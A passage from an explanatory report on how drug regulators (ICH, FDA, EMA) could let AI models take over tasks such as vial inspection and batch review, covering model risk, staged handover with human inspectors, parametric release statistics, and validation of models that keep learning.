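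The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies write shared technical guidelines, has developed several ways to shorten the wait. Its guideline Q8, first adopted in 2005, introduced the design space, a set of combinations of materials and machine settings that a company has shown to produce a good drug. For example, a company might show that a powder blends evenly at 10 to 20 turns a minute if slower speeds get more time. Once the regulator approves this range, moving within it doesn't count as a change. Software could therefore choose the speed and time for each batch without anyone asking the regulator again, but a setting outside the range would normally need new approval.

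ICH's *Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2019), known as Q12, added two more tools. The first is a list of established conditions, the legally binding parts of an application that are necessary to assure quality. A company that changes one of these must always tell the regulator, but how it does so depends on the risk:

- for a high-risk change, it needs approval before it goes ahead;
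- for a moderate- or low-risk change, it notifies the regulator shortly before or after.

If the company changes something that isn't an established condition, it only has to keep its own record, which inspectors may check.

Established conditions can cover the results of a step instead of its settings if the company understands the process well and monitors it closely. For example, an application might specify the share of cracked vials that an AI inspection model must catch, but not how the model works. The company could then retrain the model without a new application, as long as the regulator had agreed to this and the new version still met the requirement.

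The second tool is the post-approval change management protocol, which resembles the change plans that the FDA accepts for medical devices. The company submits a plan that describes the change, the tests it will run and the results it must get. After the regulator approves the plan, the company runs the tests and reports the results, often through a quicker procedure than it would otherwise need. One protocol can cover the same kind of change made repeatedly or at several factories.

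If the results miss the target, the company can't use the quicker procedure. It may replace a test in the plan only with one that is at least as good at revealing problems. It must also review the risks again just before making the change, in case it has learned something new since the approval. ICH adds that no change made this way should add any risk to patients or drug quality, a condition that poses a problem for AI inspection.

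### Releasing a drug without testing the finished product

Manufacturers already release some drugs without doing all the usual tests on the finished product. Instead, they rely on measurements taken during production, which is called real-time release testing. For example, a sensor might shine near-infrared light on each tablet, and a statistical model would use the reflected light to estimate how much drug the tablet contains.

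Parametric release is the oldest form of this. It replaces the sterility test for drugs sterilized with heat in their final containers. In 1985 the FDA approved it for certain injectable drugs sold in large containers. The sterility test can easily miss contamination. If 1% of the containers in a batch are contaminated, a sample of 20 has an 82% chance of including none of them (0.99^20).

Temperature records provide much stronger evidence. Engineers convert them into the equivalent number of minutes at 121°C, written *F*₀. A minute at 111°C counts as only a tenth of a minute, because heat kills microbes about ten times more slowly at that temperature. The expected number of survivors per container is

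*N* = *N*₀ × 10^(−*F*₀/*D*)

where *N*₀ is the number of microbes at the start and *D* is the number of minutes at 121°C that kills 90% of them. With 100 microbes and a *D* of one minute, eight minutes leaves an expected one survivor per million containers. No practical sterility test could detect contamination that rare.

A person still decides whether to release the batch. In the European Union, the Qualified Person certifies it as usual, but relies on the temperature record instead of a sterility test. ICH has also advised manufacturers not to switch to end-product testing when real-time results fail, because they could then choose whichever result they preferred. The same rule would make sense for AI. A plant that lets a model reject vials shouldn't send the rejects to a more lenient inspector when it is short of stock.

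The formula works because its assumptions are simple and engineers can check them with test microbes and thermometers. But it relies on the temperature record, which can't show whether a container later cracked and let microbes in.

### How much depends on the model

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which covers manufacturing as well as drug trials, proposes basing the amount of evidence a model needs on its "model risk." This combines model influence, which is how much the AI's output counts compared with the other evidence for a decision, and decision consequence, which is how serious and how likely the harm from a wrong decision would be. An accurate model can therefore still have a high model risk.

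In one FDA example, an AI checks how full each vial is. The consequence of an error is high because a patient could get the wrong dose. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch, so the AI's influence is low and the overall risk is medium. In another example, an AI alone decides which participants in a drug trial can go home after a dose that might cause a life-threatening reaction. The AI's influence and the consequence of an error are both high, so the overall risk is high.

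The FDA hasn't rated the uses in this table, and another assessor might rate them differently:

| Use of AI | Influence | Consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts a specification that an expert checks against test data | Low | High | Medium |
| Drafts a specification that nobody checks, as at Purolea | High | High | High |
| Inspects vials that people also inspect | Low | High | Medium |
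| Inspects vials alone | High | High | High |
| Recommends batch release to someone who has read the records | Low | High | Medium |
| Recommends batch release to someone who reads only its summary | High | High | High |

The guidance does not cover tools that draft documents with no effect on quality, such as the text of a regulatory submission. The last two rows matter most for final authority. The same person signs in both, but in the last row the signature does not reduce the model's influence.

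Companies can reduce model risk without improving the model by adding other evidence, as with the fill-volume sample, but that evidence has to reveal the same errors the model could make. A badly adjusted filling machine underfills thousands of vials, so a small sample will find the problem. Sampling is less reliable for cracks, because each one may have its own cause. If a model misses 50 cracked vials in a batch of 500,000, a random sample of 3,000 has only about a one-in-four chance of containing any of them, and finding one doesn't remove the others. A manufacturer that rated crack detection as medium-risk because it checks a sample would underestimate the risk.

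For a high-risk model, the FDA expects stricter targets and more detailed documentation. If a person is in the loop, it wants the manufacturer to test how well the person and the AI perform together, which is more than it requires of decision support software for doctors. A manufacturer whose evidence falls short can add other evidence, test more thoroughly, add controls, change the model or give up on that use.

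### Why a model alone isn't enough

Some manufacturers want to go further and let a process model replace physical checks during production. A process model is a mathematical description of a step such as mixing, and it may or may not use AI. The American GMP rules, in 21 CFR 211.110, require manufacturers to test or examine materials at important points to make sure that each batch is uniform. In another draft from January 2025, *Considerations for Complying With 21 CFR 211.110*, FDA concludes that relying solely on current process models would not meet this requirement.

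The FDA's example is a model that assumes a mixer blends powder evenly. If powder starts to clump on the walls, the assumption becomes false, but the model keeps predicting an even blend. The agency knows of no process model that can show its assumptions will hold throughout routine production and also detect when they fail. It therefore wants manufacturers to combine models with testing or monitoring. A sensor on the line can make the measurement, so they don't have to take physical samples.

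Eglovitch (2025) reports in *Advanced manufacturing* that industry groups objected, saying that models alone are sufficient and that ruling out this approach could slow the adoption of new manufacturing methods. The FDA has the better argument for now, because a sensor costs a manufacturer something but catches the failure that the model misses. The agency expects manufacturers to rely more on models as the science improves and invites them to discuss alternatives early.

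The objection would apply to software that predicted from the filling machine's settings that no vials were cracked, but not to an AI that photographs every vial, because the photographs show the product itself.

The same draft lets a machine make minor adjustments without further approval from the quality unit if they stay within scientifically justified limits that the unit approved beforehand. The unit must also review the production data before deciding on the batch.

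Tian (2026), in *AI/ML*, describes how a neural network could be given control of a line that mixes powders continuously. Tian works at the FDA but was presenting personal views. The network adjusts the ingredients to keep the drug's concentration on target. In a simulated disturbance, the concentration strayed from its target by at most 1.6%, compared with 4.4% and 37.1% under two conventional controllers. A separate near-infrared sensor checks the blend and triggers the removal of bad material, so Tian rates both the network's influence and the overall risk as medium. Tian also recommends that AI support human oversight instead of replacing it. On this line, that oversight can't include approving each adjustment, because the network has to respond within seconds.

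Neither draft is final. An earlier FDA list shows both as drafts, and they don't appear in FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which runs to October 20, 2026. The drafts aren't binding, so a manufacturer may use another method that meets the regulations. The FDA plans a separate document on AI and manufacturing quality, according to *FDA Guidance Plans for 2026*.

### Five stages for vial inspection

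Many plants would start from manual inspection. *Application of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Context of Visual Inspection* (Gassenbauer, 2025) reports a 2023 industry survey with 172 responses, in which about half of the sites still inspected vials by eye for particles and damaged containers, and 57% planned to move to machines. European GMP rules for sterile drugs already require automated inspection to be at least as good as manual inspection.

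A plant could hand over the work to AI in five stages. The approvals listed here are a plausible reading of Q12, but the approvals a plant would actually need depend on the country and on what the drug's application says about inspection.

| Stage | Evidence needed to start | Approval | What people still do | When to step back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The AI runs unseen | It finds known defects in stored photographs | The quality unit approves the test plan | Inspect every vial as before | The AI misses its targets, so engineers return it to development |
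| 2. The AI advises | It does at least as well as inspectors on each type of defect | The quality unit approves a new procedure | Decide on every vial | Inspectors catch fewer planted defects with the AI than without it |
| 3. The AI rejects alone | Few of the vials it would reject are sound | The company probably notifies the regulator | Inspect all the other vials and a sample of the rejects | Too many of the rejects turn out to be sound |
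| 4. The AI accepts alone within limits | It misses fewer defects than the regulator's agreed limit | The regulator approves the change or an earlier protocol for it | Inspect undecided vials and a sample of the accepted ones | The sample contains a dangerous defect that the AI should have caught |
| 5. People review by exception | Software flags every problem that full reviews of batch records find | The quality unit approves the procedure, and the company consults the regulator | Investigate what the software flags and certify the batch | A full review finds a problem that the software did not flag |

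In the first stage, the plant measures how well its human inspectors perform. *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing*, from the drug industry trade group IFPMA, suggests that regulators sometimes hold software to a higher standard than people because they are less familiar with it. Measuring both makes it possible to judge them by the same standard.

Drug makers have had a method for this, called the Knapp test, since about 1980. Inspectors examine each vial in a test set many times. The machine must then do at least as well, on average, on the vials that inspectors reject at least 70% of the time. Because the test uses an average, a machine can pass even if it misses most defects of one type. For example, if cracks, particles and low fills are equally common in the test set and inspectors catch 80% of each, a machine that catches every particle and low fill but only 40%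 of cracks will have the same average. The plant therefore needs a separate target for each type of defect.

It also needs enough defective vials. Suppose inspectors catch 85% of cracks. If the AI catches 90 out of 100, its true rate could plausibly be as low as 83%, which is worse than the inspectors' rate. If it catches 270 out of 300, the lower limit rises to about 86%, just above the inspectors' rate.

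The second stage saves no time, because people still decide on every vial. Automation bias could also make inspectors perform worse at this stage. The plant can keep it short, or skip it if the results from the first stage are clear. The stage would be more useful for a task such as classifying deviations, where people and the AI may each have information that the other lacks.

The AI gets its first real authority in the third stage, when it is allowed to reject vials, because a wrong rejection normally wastes only one vial. Suppose a batch of 500,000 vials contains 500 defective ones, and the AI removes 90% of them before inspectors see the rest. If the inspectors still catch 85% of the remaining defective vials, about eight get through, compared with 75 if the inspectors worked alone.

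That result may be too optimistic. At five seconds a vial, inspectors used to see a defective one about every 80 minutes. Now they see one about every 14 hours, and people miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare. If inspectors catch only 60%, 20 defective vials get through. Inspectors and the AI may also miss the same hairline cracks. Even so, the batch would probably be safer than before.

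### Letting the AI accept vials

The fourth stage saves the most work and carries the most risk. The third stage provides the evidence for it, because people have inspected every vial that the AI would have accepted. Suppose they find 425 defective vials over ten batches. If they catch 85% of the defective vials the AI missed, it missed about 500, or 50 per batch. But if they become less watchful and catch only 60%, they will find 300, and a plant that still assumes 85% will estimate that the AI missed only about 35 per batch, making it seem more accurate than it is. The plant can avoid this mistake by mixing in known defective vials to measure the inspectors' current catch rate.

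Removing the inspectors from the current process would raise the number of missed defects per batch from about eight, in the third stage, to 50. That would still improve on the original process, in which inspectors alone missed 75. But ICH's condition that a change should add no risk seems to rule out removing them, and so does the requirement in Europe's draft Annex 22 that a model perform at least as well as the process it replaces.

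A regulator could reasonably use the original process as the standard, because otherwise a company that temporarily combined people and AI would never be allowed to stop. But the regulator should announce this standard before the first stage, so that nobody can choose the comparison after seeing the results.

The plant can also avoid most of the loss by letting the AI accept only the vials it is most confident about and send the least certain 2% to inspectors. They would then examine 10,000 vials, which takes about 14 hours per batch instead of nearly 700. If those vials include 40 of the 50 defective ones that the AI would have missed, inspectors who catch 85% will find 34, and 16 will get through. That is twice as many as in the third stage, but far fewer than at the start.

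Before the third stage begins, the company could use a change management protocol to propose that the AI may accept vials on its own if it meets a set target for each type of defect over ten consecutive batches. The protocol should cover only the drug and type of vial on which the plant tested the model. The FDA encourages manufacturers to contact its Emerging Technology Program before they start using AI in production.

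Stepping back to an earlier stage changes who decides about the next batch, while stopping the line affects only the current one. Returning to the third stage would again require nearly 700 hours of inspection per batch, which would take ten trained inspectors about two weeks. A plant that had let its inspectors go couldn't do it at all. Managers would then be under pressure to keep using a model they no longer trusted. The company should therefore keep enough trained people, another validated machine or enough finished stock to make stepping back feasible.

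### Reviewing only the exceptions

In the last stage, people also stop reading the whole inspection record for every batch. Software compares the record with limits that the quality unit has approved, and shows a reviewer only the exceptions, such as a missed camera test or an unusual number of rejects. The Qualified Person or quality unit still decides whether to release the batch.

American law makes this step uncertain because it requires the quality unit to review and approve all production records. The FDA would have to accept a validated software check as part of that review. The GMP rules already allow something similar for tasks such as weighing ingredients, which normally require one person to do the work and another to check it. Automated equipment can take one of the two roles if a person confirms that it worked properly.

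Evidence also builds up much more slowly at this stage, because each batch counts as only one case. By the same 3/*n* calculation as for prescriptions, a plant would need 300 batches without a missed problem to show that the software misses problems in fewer than 1% of batches. At two batches a week, that would take almost three years. A plant could learn faster by testing the software on copies of old records with known errors added, but it would still be wise to review some batches in full indefinitely.

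### Models that keep learning

These stages assume that the model stays the same unless someone replaces it. IFPMA says that most models in drug manufacturing are fixed in this way, but it sees learning during use as a future strength of AI. It suggests that companies could use change management protocols for models that learn during use, with performance targets that each updated version must meet.

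Regulators are more cautious, though not equally so. Europe's draft Annex 22 would keep models that learn during use out of critical applications. Before its workshop in June 2026, EMA asked experts how a manufacturer could validate such a model at all. It was particularly concerned about uses in which errors are hard to detect but could seriously harm patients. In its draft, the FDA allows for models that change themselves but expects manufacturers to monitor them, evaluate the changes and repeat some tests when necessary. Even a fixed model can get worse if a new glass supplier or an aging lamp makes the pictures look different, a problem known as data drift.

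Drift is the best argument for IFPMA's proposal, because a plant that can't update its model may have to keep using one that no longer suits its vials. But a protocol with a simple pass mark has several weaknesses when a company uses it repeatedly.

An inadequate version of the AI can pass the test by luck. If each such version has a 5% chance of passing and the company tries 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). The company should therefore limit the number of attempts and use fresh test vials.

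Small losses can also add up. If each version is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could reduce the share of cracks the AI catches from 90% to 80%, a lower share than the inspectors it replaced caught. Each version should have to match the first approved one. ICH already expects a protocol that covers several changes to address their combined effect.

Retraining may also reinforce the model's mistakes. If every vial the model accepted is labeled sound in the training data, a cracked vial it missed becomes an example of a good one, and the next version will be more likely to miss similar cracks. Only vials that a person or another reliable test has checked should go into the training data.

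With these precautions, IFPMA's proposal would work for a model that engineers retrain away from the production line and then freeze for testing. It would not work for a model that changes after every vial, because the model would have changed again before the plant had the test results. Vials don't change fast enough to justify learning after each one. A plant that wants to try it could run the learning model unseen beside the fixed one, as in the first stage, and put a frozen copy into use only after that copy has passed the tests.
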